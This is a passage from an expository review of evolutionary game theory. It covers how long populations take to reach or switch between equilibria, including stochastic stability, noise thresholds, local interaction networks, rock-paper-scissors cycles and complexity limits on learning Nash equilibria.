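People also unlearn cooperation slowly. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which most participants played 30 repeated games with changing partners. Participants gradually learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect, and the first defection came earlier as they gained experience. To see what would happen after many more games, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated it.

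When games lasted eight rounds and the payoffs were most favourable to cooperation, more than 80% of simulated players could still be cooperating in the first round after long experience, and cooperation was still slowly declining after 1,000 repeated games. In the other versions of the experiment, cooperation quickly fell below 10%. The payoffs were the main reason for the difference. When the simulated players from the slow version played for the less favourable payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. In the slow version, several of the popular strategies earned almost as much as the best one, so players had little reason to switch. Embrey and colleagues can't rule out that cooperation there would eventually level off above zero.

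### Why a stall looks like an equilibrium

During most of a stall, little visibly changes. In the saddle example, the wait lasts 276 time units, and the invading strategy's share stays below 1% for the first 184. Random variation could easily hide a change that small. Chance can also lengthen or shorten the stall (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients*).

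Francis and colleagues show how this can mislead a statistician. They simulated a native species and an invader, with parameters that made the invader-free state a saddle. Early on, the data looked like random variation around a stable equilibrium, and standard time-series methods got the dynamics wrong. When they fitted a model that assumed a stable equilibrium to these data, the results suggested that adding natives would control the invader about as well as removing invaders. In the simulated system, adding natives worked much worse.

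Even decades of real data may not show whether a population has reached equilibrium or only stalled. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers added nitrogen to grassland for several years, and two European species displaced the diverse native plants. Those species still dominated decades after the additions stopped, even though soil nitrogen had returned to its original low level. According to Francis and colleagues, this could be a second stable state, in which case the native plants will not return without help, or a slow passage near a saddle, in which case they eventually will.

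Slow change can also have a cause outside the system. *Singularities of transient processes in dynamics and beyond* (Gorban, 2020) lists three explanations for an unexpectedly long delay: external conditions are drifting, the system's own dynamics are slow, or the model predicts the wrong final state. A system may also come close to its final state, leave, and return, so Gorban distinguishes the first time it enters that neighbourhood from the last. A population that has come close to the predicted equilibrium may therefore still take a long time to settle there.

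The most direct check is to work out from the payoffs whether any rare strategy could grow, but this requires knowing the payoffs and the possible strategies. When these are unknown, it helps to observe more of the system. Morozov and colleagues suggest tracking the species that interact with the one of interest, because they may show a clearer trend. Tracking the responders helps in the same way in the small ultimatum game. In the example with equal noise, more than 98% of offers remain high for nearly all of the 380 units, while the share of responders who would accept a low offer climbs from 50% to 67%.

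## How long does chance take to move a population between equilibria, and what speeds it up?

Under the replicator equation, a population of hare hunters with only a few stag hunters goes back to hunting hare. But real populations are finite, and their members make mistakes, try new things and have bad luck. If enough of this happens at about the same time, the population crosses into the other basin. Each equilibrium is therefore metastable, meaning that the population stays there for a very long time but eventually leaves by chance.

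### Why rare errors favour one equilibrium

Suppose 30 people play the stag hunt with one another in every period. Each chooses the best reply to what the others did last time, but with a small probability ε chooses the other option by mistake. It takes 8 simultaneous errors to move the population from everyone hunting stag to everyone hunting hare, and 23 to move it back. The probability of n simultaneous errors is roughly proportional to εⁿ, so as ε falls, the move to stag becomes rarer much faster than the move to hare. As ε approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, even though each person gets 3 from hare and would get 4 if everyone hunted stag.

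Hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium of this game. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy earns more against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Here hare earns 3 against such an opponent, and stag earns 2. The risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin.

An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time a population spends there doesn't fall toward zero as random errors become rarer. Usually only one equilibrium is. *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced the concept and showed that it differs from both an ESS and an attractor. For example, hunting stag is an ESS and an attractor, but it isn't stochastically stable. In 1993 Mailath, Kandori and Rob, and separately Peyton Young, found that in models with best replies and rare errors, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the stochastically stable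 one in games like the stag hunt.

Other models can select a different equilibrium. The learners in Binmore and Samuelson's model sometimes end up at the equilibrium with the higher payoff even when the other is risk-dominant. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies games where one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case, as in the stag hunt. Large populations select the safer equilibrium when their risk tolerance is below some threshold, and the higher-payoff one when it is above. In some games, the same equilibrium is selected whatever the attitude to risk.

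### How the wait grows with the population

All of this concerns the ultralong run, and the important question is how long that is. In a simpler game, everybody uses an old standard B when a better standard A becomes available. Two people who both use A earn 2 each, two who both use B earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. A is also risk-dominant, and it becomes the best reply once a third of the population uses it.

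If everybody plays the best reply in each period except for a 5% chance of error, a population of 30 needs at least 10 simultaneous errors to switch equilibria. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of this is about 1.2 in a million per period, so the expected wait is about 860,000 periods. A population of 60 needs at least 20 errors, which raises the expected wait to about 1.8 × 10¹¹ periods. The table shows how the expected wait depends on the error rate.

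| Number of people | 1% errors | 5% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15** | 3.6 million periods | 1,600 | 79 |
| **30** | 4 × 10¹² | 860,000 | 2,200 |
| **60** | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 million |

Errors do not accumulate from one period to the next. Nine errors out of 30 leave B as the best reply, so everybody goes back to B in the next period.

For large populations the expected wait has the form

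T ≈ C · exp(N · S),

where N is the number of people, S is the height of the barrier, and C changes slowly with N. In this example

S = ⅓ ln(⅓/ε) + ⅔ ln(⅔/(1 − ε)),

which is 0.40 when ε is 5%. Each additional person therefore multiplies the wait by about 1.5.

The same exponential form appears when people imitate one another instead of working out best replies. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (Ohtsuki and Kato, 2014) models a population in which people copy others, more often when the others earn more, and sometimes make mistakes in copying. The barrier between equilibria rose with the strength of selection, so stronger selection lengthens the mixing time of a coordination game.

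Moves between equilibria depend on very unlikely events, so approximations that work well for ordinary fluctuations can fail badly. Replacing the binomial distribution with a normal one of the same mean and variance gives an expected wait of 1.4 × 10²² periods for 60 people, about 10¹¹ times too long. Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, found a similar problem with the diffusion equations that biologists often use for large populations, which correctly describe fluctuations around an equilibrium but can be wrong about which equilibrium is favoured.

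### Mixtures that last until one strategy takes over

Chance can also end the coexistence of two strategies, such as the stable mixture in Hawk–Dove. In a finite population without mutation, random fluctuations eventually eliminate one of the strategies permanently, so the mixture is metastable and the population ends in fixation.

To describe the population before that happens, one can ask how likely each state is given that both strategies are still present. After a while these conditional probabilities stop changing, and mathematicians call the result a quasi-stationary distribution. Zhou and Qian calculate it for the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual at a time reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. If x is the share of strategy A and f_A and f_B are the two fitnesses, the quasi-stationary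 probability of x is roughly proportional to exp(−Nψ(x)), where

ψ(x) = −∫₀ˣ ln(f_A(y)/f_B(y)) dy.

ψ is like a landscape in which selection moves the population downhill and only chance moves it uphill. A coordination game has two valleys with a hill between them. Hawk–Dove has a single valley, at its mixed equilibrium.

With the Hawk–Dove payoffs used earlier and a background payoff of 2, the climb from the even split has a height of 0.08 to all doves and 0.14 to all hawks. Doves are therefore more likely to take over, and every extra 100 individuals multiply the expected time to fixation by roughly 2,900. With a background payoff of 100, that factor is only about 1.3. So under weak selection, even a fairly large population may lose one of the strategies quite soon.

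A long-lasting state of this kind may not resemble the equilibrium of the replicator equation. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues, 2021) simulated two populations, males and females, where one side gains when their choices match and the other when they differ. The only equilibrium is an even split in both populations. With 100 or 200 individuals on each side, the populations circled the even split at a distance for a long time before fixation. The average state was still the even split, so the equilibrium would correctly predict the average but not the state at most moments. The circle shrinks to a point only as the populations approach infinite size.

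### Small neighbourhoods

In the models so far, everybody interacts with everybody else. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that when large populations match uniformly like this, play depends mostly on history, because errors take too long to have any effect. Errors can plausibly determine the outcome when people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose people stand in a circle and play the two-standards game with the person on either side. A is now the best reply for anybody with at least one neighbour who uses it. Two adjacent A users therefore keep using it unless they make a mistake, and their neighbours adopt it as soon as they reconsider. Two adjacent B users surrounded by A users switch to A when they reconsider, because each has a neighbour who uses A.

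If people reconsider one at a time, a single error is usually enough to start A spreading. Someone who tries A by mistake will go back to B when they next reconsider, but there is about a two in three chance that one of their two neighbours reconsiders first and switches to A. With a 5% error rate, a rough calculation gives about five reconsiderations per person before half the circle uses A, whether the circle has a thousand members or a million.

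Ellison considers one small neighbourhood and assumes the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever uses A. Even then, after some fixed number of periods, everybody inside is very likely to be using A. A large population contains many such neighbourhoods changing at the same time, and links between them can only speed up the change to A, so the wait doesn't depend on the number of neighbourhoods.

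Physicists call this process nucleation, after the way crystals and droplets form. On a square grid where people adopt A if at least two of their four neighbours use it, a rectangular block of A users can't grow without errors. But if one person next to a side of the block adopts A by mistake, the rest of that row follows. Errors can also erode the block, so it grows only if it starts large enough. The required size doesn't increase with the population.

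So and colleagues found the same thing for patches of people arranged in a ring, with migration between neighbouring patches. Below a critical length, the barrier grows in proportion to the length of the ring, because the whole population has to switch together. Above it, the barrier out of the less favoured equilibrium stops growing, while the barrier out of the favoured one keeps growing. The wait is still exponential in the number of people in each patch, so this helps only if the population grows by adding patches.

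The wait depends on how many failed matches (links between a user of A and a user of B) arise as A spreads, rather than on the number of connections, so fewer connections don't always mean faster change. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, calculated the wait for any fixed network, in a model where people are less likely to make errors that lose them more payoff. As A spreads one person at a time, the number of failed matches rises and then falls, while the benefit from A's higher payoff accumulates. The number of failed matches minus this benefit reaches a peak, whose height depends on the order in which people switch. The lowest possible peak determines the exponent in the waiting time (strictly, the lowest possible peak for the slowest part of the network).

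In a circle, a block of A users has just two links to the outside, however long it gets. In a random network, a group's outside links increase roughly in proportion to its size until it is a large part of the population. When A's advantage is not too large, the exponent grows as follows:

| Network | Growth of the exponent with the number of people n |
|---|---|
| Links only to people nearby, as on a grid | None |
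| Grid plus random links that are mostly short | At least about log n / log log n |
| Grid plus random links that are often long | At least in proportion to n |
| Random network where everybody has the same number of links | At least in proportion to n |

Well-connected networks can therefore be the slowest to switch equilibria, even if everybody has only a few links. A new standard spreads only to people who have enough contacts already using it, and long-distance links scatter the early users among people who don't use it. Diseases spread faster on these networks, since a single infected contact can be enough to pass one on.

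Local interaction also helps some kinds of learner more than others. *Deterministic Equations for Stochastic Spatial Evolutionary Games* (2010) compares players who imitate their neighbours with players who choose noisy best replies in a spatial coordination game. The players who chose noisy best replies all moved to the better equilibrium exponentially fast. The imitators formed a spatial pattern, and many of them could remain at the worse equilibrium for a long time.

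### Fewer errors at a time

The waits in the two-standards game are long because many people must make errors in the same period. Binmore and Samuelson argue that this requirement comes from assuming that people otherwise always choose the best reply. In their model, learning is noisy, so an agent may abandon a good strategy after a disappointing result and copy someone who uses a worse one. A single mutation is then enough to introduce A, after which bad luck and imitation can move the population out of the basin.

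The Moran process works in a similar way and makes the effect easy to calculate. In a population of 30 individuals who all use B, with a background payoff of 2, a single A mutant has about one chance in 91 of taking over. If one birth in a million produces such a mutant, the expected wait is about 3 million generations. By comparison, 30 people who choose the best reply except for one error in a million choices would wait about 3 × 10⁵² periods.

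Even with noisy learning, the wait still depends on population size. In the Moran example the barrier is 0.066, so each extra 100 individuals multiply the wait by roughly 700. Noisy learning greatly shortens the wait when mutations are rare, but helps much less when the population is very large.

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, showed that evolution is also faster when a population can move between steady states in a series of small steps. Suppose that five simultaneous errors among 30 people lead to an intermediate state that persists, and five more lead from there to the final one. If each person errs 5% of the time, each step takes about 64 periods on average. If the population rarely falls back, the whole move takes about 130 periods, compared with 860,000 when all ten errors have to happen at once.

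Ellison measures this with two numbers, the radius and the coradius. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of errors that can take the population out of its basin. The coradius is the number needed to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point. A modified coradius subtracts a correction for steady states along the way. If the radius is larger than the modified coradius, the equilibrium is stochastically stable, and the expected wait to reach it grows no faster than ε raised to minus the modified coradius.

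Oddly, a penalty for switching strategies can speed up a population's move between equilibria. It creates states in which nobody gains by switching, and these can serve as intermediate steps.

### Noise above a threshold

Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, asked whether errors really have to be so rare. They kept the assumption that everybody interacts with everybody, and let people reconsider one at a time. If A pays 1 + α and B pays 1, a person who sees that a share x of the population uses A chooses A with probability

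p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − (2 + α)x))).

This is the logit rule, under which errors that lose more payoff are less likely. A larger β means less noise. When nobody uses A yet, the probability of choosing it is 1/(1 + e^β), called the initial error rate.

In a large population, the share x of A users changes at the rate p(x) − x per reconsideration, where p(x) is the probability that someone who reconsiders chooses A. When noise is low, p(x) equals x at some small share, and adoption stops there unless a rare run of chance choices takes it further. As noise increases, this stable equilibrium merges with the unstable one above it and both disappear. Adoption then continues until most people use A, and the time this takes has an upper bound that doesn't depend on population size.

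When β is at most 2, this happens for any positive payoff gain α. That corresponds to an initial error rate of at least 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. With less noise, A has to be sufficiently better than B. Solving Kreindler and Young's equations gives these minimum gains:

| Initial error rate | Payoff gain needed for a bounded wait |
|---|---|
| 12% or more | Any gain |
| 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 2% | 290% |
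| 1% | 610% |

(Their own simpler formula is slightly more cautious, and gives 81% instead of 74% for 5% errors.)

Above the threshold, waits can be very short. Kreindler and Young report that with initial error rates of about 5%, most of the population typically adopts A after 20 to 50 revisions per person, which is similar to the waits in Ellison's simulations with local interaction. Close to the threshold, a ghost attractor slows adoption. With 5% errors, A reaches half the population after about 13 revisions per person if its payoff is twice B's, 30 if its payoff is 80% higher, and 55 if it is 76% higher. If it is 70% higher, the wait grows exponentially with population size.

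The wait is 13 revisions here, while 60 people with 5% errors waited 1.8 × 10¹¹ periods for the same payoffs, because the 5% means different things in the two models. Under the logit rule, it is only the starting rate. Once 12% of people use A, choosing A gives up less payoff, and people who reconsider choose it 13% of the time, which is just enough to keep its share rising. With a constant error rate of 5%, the share using A hovers around 5%. The error rate in that model would have to be about a third for the wait to be bounded.

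Kreindler and Young also point out that their result doesn't require anyone to make mistakes. The same equations describe a population in which everybody always chooses what they prefer, but some people have a fixed personal taste for A or B. A few people who like A regardless of what others choose can start the process.

Limited information is another source of noise. Kreindler and Young describe an earlier result by William Sandholm for people who see only a random sample of others' choices. With samples of two, anyone who sees at least one A user adopts A when it has a higher payoff than B. The share using A, x, then grows at the rate x(1 − x), so it goes from 5% to half in about three revisions per person. If nobody uses A at the start, though, sampling alone can't introduce it. Sampling also helps A spread under the logit rule. According to *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous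 payoff distortion* (2026), when A is rare, samples that happen to contain too many A users raise adoption more than samples with too few lower it.

That paper also discusses a technology-adoption game in which a temporary rise in noise is enough to move the population to the better technology. Once noise passes the critical point, the low-adoption equilibrium disappears and the population moves towards the better technology. If noise later falls, the population stays there because it is already in the high-adoption equilibrium's basin of attraction.

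### What the results assume

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, gave general conditions for fast convergence that cover both local interaction and noisy best replies. They say that a population converges fast to a set of states if, as the population grows, the expected time to reach the set stays bounded and the probability of moving away from it within any fixed time goes to zero.

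The proof of the first part uses a nonnegative quantity V that falls on average by at least a fixed amount c per period whenever the population is outside the set. The expected wait to reach the set is then at most the starting value of V divided by c, which is 24 periods if V starts at 12 and c is 0.5. This bound doesn't depend on population size as long as V and c don't.

In Kreindler and Young's model, the share of people not yet using A works as V. This choice fails on Ellison's circle, because in some states A isn't expected to spread. On the circle, V can instead combine the number of people using A with the number for whom A is the best reply, in suitable proportions.

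Ellison and colleagues used the method on a case that earlier proofs couldn't handle. People stand in a circle and respond to their two neighbours and two randomly drawn members of the population. With payoffs of 2 for A and 1 for B, A is the best reply if at least two of those four use it. Without errors, small clusters of A users shrink and disappear. With a constant error rate above 6.5%, the population quickly converges to states where nearly everybody uses A.

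This seems to contradict Montanari and Saberi, who found that long-distance links can make the wait exponential. The results differ partly because the links in their model are permanent, while players in Ellison and colleagues' model draw new partners each time, but more because the two papers treat noise differently. The table compares how the main results treat noise.

| Result | Who interacts | Treatment of noise | Wait as the population grows |
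|---|---|---|---|
| Mailath and colleagues; Young | Everybody | Constant error rate, taken to zero | Exponential |
| Ellison (1993) | Neighbours | Constant error rate, small but fixed | Bounded |
| Binmore and Samuelson | Everybody | Noisy learning, with mutation taken to zero | Shorter, but still exponential |
| Ellison (2000) | Depends on the game | Error rate taken to zero | Depends on the intermediate steps |
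| Montanari and Saberi | Fixed network | Costly errors rarer, noise taken to zero | Depends on the network |
| Kreindler and Young | Everybody | Costly errors rarer, noise fixed | Bounded above a threshold |
| Ellison and colleagues, circle example | Neighbours and random partners | Constant error rate, fixed | Bounded above 6.5% errors |

Most of these results are compatible, because they answer different questions. Taking noise to zero identifies a single equilibrium, but it also makes every wait grow without bound. On a circle of 30 people who err one time in a million, the first error that spreads comes after about 50,000 revisions per person. Kreindler and Young make the same criticism of Montanari and Saberi's fast networks. The wait on those networks doesn't depend on population size, but it is still enormous, because with vanishing noise even one person takes extremely long to try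 A.

The main disagreement is about which kind of noise is realistic. A constant error rate implies that people make disastrous mistakes as often as trivial ones, which seems implausible, and economists have used the logit rule to describe choices in laboratory experiments. But even under the logit rule, the wait depends on how much noise there is. In a large population where everybody interacts and A's payoff is twice B's, the wait is 13 revisions if the initial error rate is 5%, but grows exponentially with the population size if it is 1%.

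More noise also makes the prediction less definite. With an initial error rate of 12% and a payoff gain of 10%, the population can't get stuck at B, but it settles with only about 79% of people using A.

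## Do the dynamics always arrive, and how long can arrival take in complicated games?

Most of the populations described so far reach an equilibrium given enough time, but in some games a population never settles. The simplest such game is rock-paper-scissors.

### Going round in circles

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock. Suppose a tie pays nothing. The only Nash equilibrium is then a third of each, whatever a win pays and a loss costs. Under the replicator equation, though, as Hofbauer and Sigmund explain, the population approaches that equilibrium only if wins pay more than losses cost. Linearising the equation gives these figures for a population that starts close to the equilibrium:

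| A win pays | A loss costs | Time to go round once | Distance from equilibrium after one circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 14 units | Down by 65% |
| 1 | 1 | 10.9 units | Unchanged |
| 0.55 | 1 | 14 units | Almost tripled |

When wins and losses are equal, the game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock's payoff is then the share of scissors minus the share of paper, and likewise for the others, so the three payoffs add up to zero. The logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff, so the product of the shares never changes, and the population goes round a closed loop forever. Wider loops take longer. A population that starts with 98% rock and 1% each of paper and scissors takes about 28 units of time to return to its starting point.

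In the last row the population spirals outwards. It approaches all rock, then all paper, then all scissors, getting closer each time around. Each of these states is a saddle, and the population lingers near it before moving on. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, showed that the stays lengthen geometrically. With these payoffs, each stay is eventually about 1.8 times as long as the one before (1 divided by 0.55). If one stay lasts 20 time units, the tenth after it lasts about 7,900.

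In a real population the rare strategies would die out during one of these stays. Gaunersdorfer notes that one can't predict which strategy will be left, and that a migrant or mutant can start the cycle again.

Even in the zero-sum game, the population spirals outwards if generations are discrete. With a background payoff of c, each strategy's share is multiplied by 1 + f/c, where f is its payoff from the game. These three factors average 1, and three positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore falls every generation. When c is 10, a small loop takes about 109 generations, and each loop is 20% wider than the last. When c is 100, a loop takes about 1,090 generations and is only 2% wider than the last.

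Groups of human players can also cycle between strategies. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight people played games of this kind in continuous time. When participants could adjust their strategies only slowly, the mix of strategies in the group went through clear cycles, whose direction, frequency and amplitude were consistent with standard learning models.

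### Correct on average

The equilibrium still predicts the average shares over a closed loop, which are a third for each strategy. Each strategy's share ends the loop where it started, so its average growth rate over the loop is zero. All three strategies therefore earn the same on average. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, all three would also earn the same at the average shares, and that happens only when each share is a third.

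But the population may never look like its average over time, as in Denisov and colleagues' simulations of males and females. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) make this point about time averages generally in *Disc Game Dynamics*. On the 28-unit loop, at least one strategy has a share of 1% or less at every moment. Averaging over many separate populations at one date could replace averaging over time, but only if the populations were suitably spread around the loop, and it is unclear what would spread them.

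In the outward spiral, even the average fails to converge. Each stay at a strategy is so long that it makes up 45% of all the time elapsed by its end, so the average keeps shifting towards the current strategy. At the end of a long stay at rock, the average is about 54% rock, 30% scissors and 16% paper. At the end of the next stay, paper's share is about 54%.

Larger zero-sum games behave much like the small one. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, proved that if some equilibrium uses every strategy, almost every population keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. If no equilibrium does, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out. So equilibrium analysis can identify strategies that will disappear, even when it can't predict how common the survivors will be at any given time. Outside zero-sum games, simulations of the replicator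 equation have produced chaos with only four strategies.

### Steps that are too large

A population can also miss an equilibrium by overshooting it. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three discrete-time models that become the replicator equation as the time step shrinks. The first is biological reproduction. In the second, people compare themselves with a random member of the population and copy those who earn more. The third is a learning rule called exponential weights, in which a payoff advantage of *a* multiplies a strategy's odds by e^(δ*a*) each round, where δ is the step size.

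They applied all three to games with two strategies where the rarer one does better, such as Hawk–Dove. The continuous equation always converges in these games, and so does the biological model, whatever its step size. With exponential weights and the Hawk–Dove payoffs used earlier, the population converges if δ is at most 4. Above 4, so many individuals switch to whichever strategy was doing better that it becomes far too common. At δ = 5, the population ends up alternating between about 14% and 86% hawks. In games where the equilibrium isn't an even split, large enough steps cause chaos, where tiny differences in the starting state lead to completely different paths.

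The imitation model becomes chaotic at large steps if the equilibrium share is between about 44% and 56%, but always converges if that share is below a third or above two thirds.

These are big steps. At δ = 4, an advantage of one unit multiplies a strategy's odds by 55 in a single round. With steps of ordinary size, the replicator equation remains a good guide to two-strategy games like these. But the results show that stronger reactions can shorten the time to equilibrium only up to a point. In this Hawk–Dove example, small deviations disappear fastest at δ = 2, and larger steps make the population swing back and forth.

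### How common is failure?

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) tested this by generating two-player games with random payoffs. They looked for best-reply cycles, in which two players take turns choosing the best reply to each other's last move and end up repeating the same sequence of moves forever.

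Such cycles become common as the number of available moves grows. With 30 moves per player and no correlation between the two players' payoffs, 84% of games have at least one cycle, and 36% have no equilibrium in pure strategies (where neither player randomises). Cycles are even more common when the players compete. With only 10 moves but a correlation of −0.7, so that what helps one player usually hurts the other, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle. Cycles are much rarer when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned.

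People rarely play strict best replies, so Pangallo and colleagues also simulated six more realistic learning rules, including the replicator dynamics for two populations. They used 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and tried 100 starting points in each. The share of a game's attractors made up of best-reply cycles predicted how often each rule failed to converge, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for all six.

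Some rules had 5,000 steps to converge and others only 500, and a run that hadn't converged by then counted as a failure. This is arguably the right way to count for someone who wants to predict a population's state after a limited number of steps, but it means that the simulations can't distinguish games where a rule never converges from games where it converges late.

### Rules that work in every game

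The replicator equation fails in some games, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that no rule in a large class leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The rules they studied are uncoupled, meaning that each player's behaviour can depend on their own payoffs and on what others have done, but not on the others' payoffs. The replicator equation for two populations is uncoupled, since each population responds only to its own payoffs.

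One version of the result covers players who react only to the current state, in games with a pure-strategy equilibrium. A player who is already choosing a best reply can't tell whether the others are too, because she doesn't know their payoffs. If they are, the players are at an equilibrium and she must stay put. She therefore has to stay put whenever she is choosing a best reply, in every game. In some games, players who follow this rule can never reach the equilibrium, whatever they do when they aren't choosing a best reply.

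Some uncoupled rules do reach an approximate equilibrium. According to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016), these rules all rely on exhaustive search, in which a player who notices that she could do better picks a new action at random. If 30 players have two options each, there are about a billion combinations to search.

In games without exact numerical coincidences in their payoffs, a coupled rule can always reach a Nash equilibrium by picking one and moving straight towards it. But working out which way to move is as hard as finding the equilibrium in the first place. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) conjecture that every rule that always works has a similar problem, but nobody has proved this. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) presents a theorem that in some games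 no dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria, even if players know everything. Biggar and colleagues point out that this theorem is narrow, because it depends on a game with exact coincidences in its payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence.

### What "exponential" means

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but no one knows a general method of finding one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This matters for populations because a computer can simulate them. If some easily simulated process of selection reached equilibrium quickly in every game, simulating it would be such a method.

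That argument assumes that no fast algorithm exists, but an argument based on communication doesn't need this assumption. If players know only their own payoffs, they have to learn about the others through play, and each round reveals a limited amount, so the number of rounds is at least roughly the amount of information they must exchange. Hart and Yishay Mansour showed that this amount can grow exponentially with the number of players, n, for an exact equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein extended the result to approximate equilibria. When each player has two actions, any uncoupled rule needs at least 2^(cn) rounds in some games, for some constant c > 0, even if a small fraction of players are exempt from the equilibrium condition.

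The proof doesn't give a useful value for c. If c were 0.1, 100 players would need about 1,000 rounds, 200 would need a million, and 500 would need 10¹⁵. But n is the number of players who each have their own payoffs, not the number of individuals in a population, so a million animals that all play Hawk–Dove for the same payoffs count as a very small game. In a single population where everybody has the same payoff table, there is nothing to communicate, so only the computational argument applies, and the size of the game is its number of strategies. The communication bound matters when many different groups adapt to one another, such as the species in an ecosystem or the firms in an economy.

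For two players with N strategies each, the bound is much weaker. The number of rounds must grow at least as fast as some power of N, and that power may be small.

### Slow and fast in zero-sum games

Simple learning rules can take very long to reach equilibrium even in zero-sum games, which are among the easy cases because a computer can find their equilibria quickly. In fictitious play, which dates from around 1950, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. The players' averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the total the two players could gain by deviating from their averages shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

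Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single power of t is a safe guarantee. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, they build a series of larger and larger games, in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k) for any whole number k from 2 upwards:

| Actions per player | Gap after t rounds shrinks like | Extra rounds needed to cut the gap tenfold |
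|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

A small change to the rule greatly reduces the number of rounds needed. If players choose better strategies more often instead of always choosing the best, the number needed for a gap of ε grows only like log(N)/ε², as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. This is the exponential weights rule again, with steps that shrink over time.

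All these results are about averages. Computer scientists have recently worked on last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies the players are actually using approach equilibrium. This can be considerably slower than convergence of the averages. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies players who see only their own payoffs. In this setting, no uncoupled rule can guarantee that the typical (root-mean-square) gap shrinks faster than t^(−1/4), compared with t^(−1/2) for averages. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000. Near equilibrium, one player's strategy makes the other's options almost equally good, so the second player learns very little from each round, much as selection fades in the ultimatum game.

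The fast rate returns if players can also see each other's actions. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose gap shrinks at the best possible rate, √(N/t), up to logarithmic factors. It builds on an idea from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The idea is roughly to run a learning process in the background and play its average.

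That works well for software, but it isn't a plausible model of natural selection, because animals don't inherit the average strategy of all earlier generations. Players designed to use these algorithms can reach equilibrium quickly in zero-sum games, while the replicator equation keeps circling in the same games.

### Where arrival is easier

Under the replicator equation, a single population with only two strategies always converges. Among games with more players and strategies, potential games are the best-known class that reliably converges. In these games, a quantity called the potential rises whenever a player switches to a strategy that is better for them. The potential can't rise forever, so a series of such switches must end, and it can end only at an equilibrium.

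Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers using it. If all of them start on the same road and switch one at a time whenever that shortens their own journey, they reach an even split after 50 switches. The potential also gives an upper bound on the number of switches without tracing each one. It can rise by at most 2,500 here, and each switch raises it by at least 1, so the drivers need at most 2,500 switches wherever they start.

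However, *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) mentions that fictitious play can take exponentially long to converge in potential games. Many potential games, such as the stag hunt, also have several equilibria, and dynamics that quickly reach one can then take a long time to reach a better one.

*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) describes a game as a network of arrows, each going from one combination of strategies to another that a single player would prefer to switch to. A combination with no arrows leading out is an equilibrium. If the arrows never form a loop, players who keep improving must reach an equilibrium. The broader class of weakly acyclic games allows loops, but every combination has at least one path to an equilibrium, so players who choose among improvements at random will eventually reach one.

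Reaching equilibrium can again take a long time. In 2016 Itai Arieli and Peyton Young estimated how long it takes large populations playing weakly acyclic games. If chance affects each individual separately, the time can grow exponentially with population size, even when the payoffs are simple. These independent effects cancel out in a large population, so the population rarely leaves a loop. If shocks affect many individuals at once, they don't cancel out, and the time stays bounded however large the population is.

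### Worst cases and typical cases

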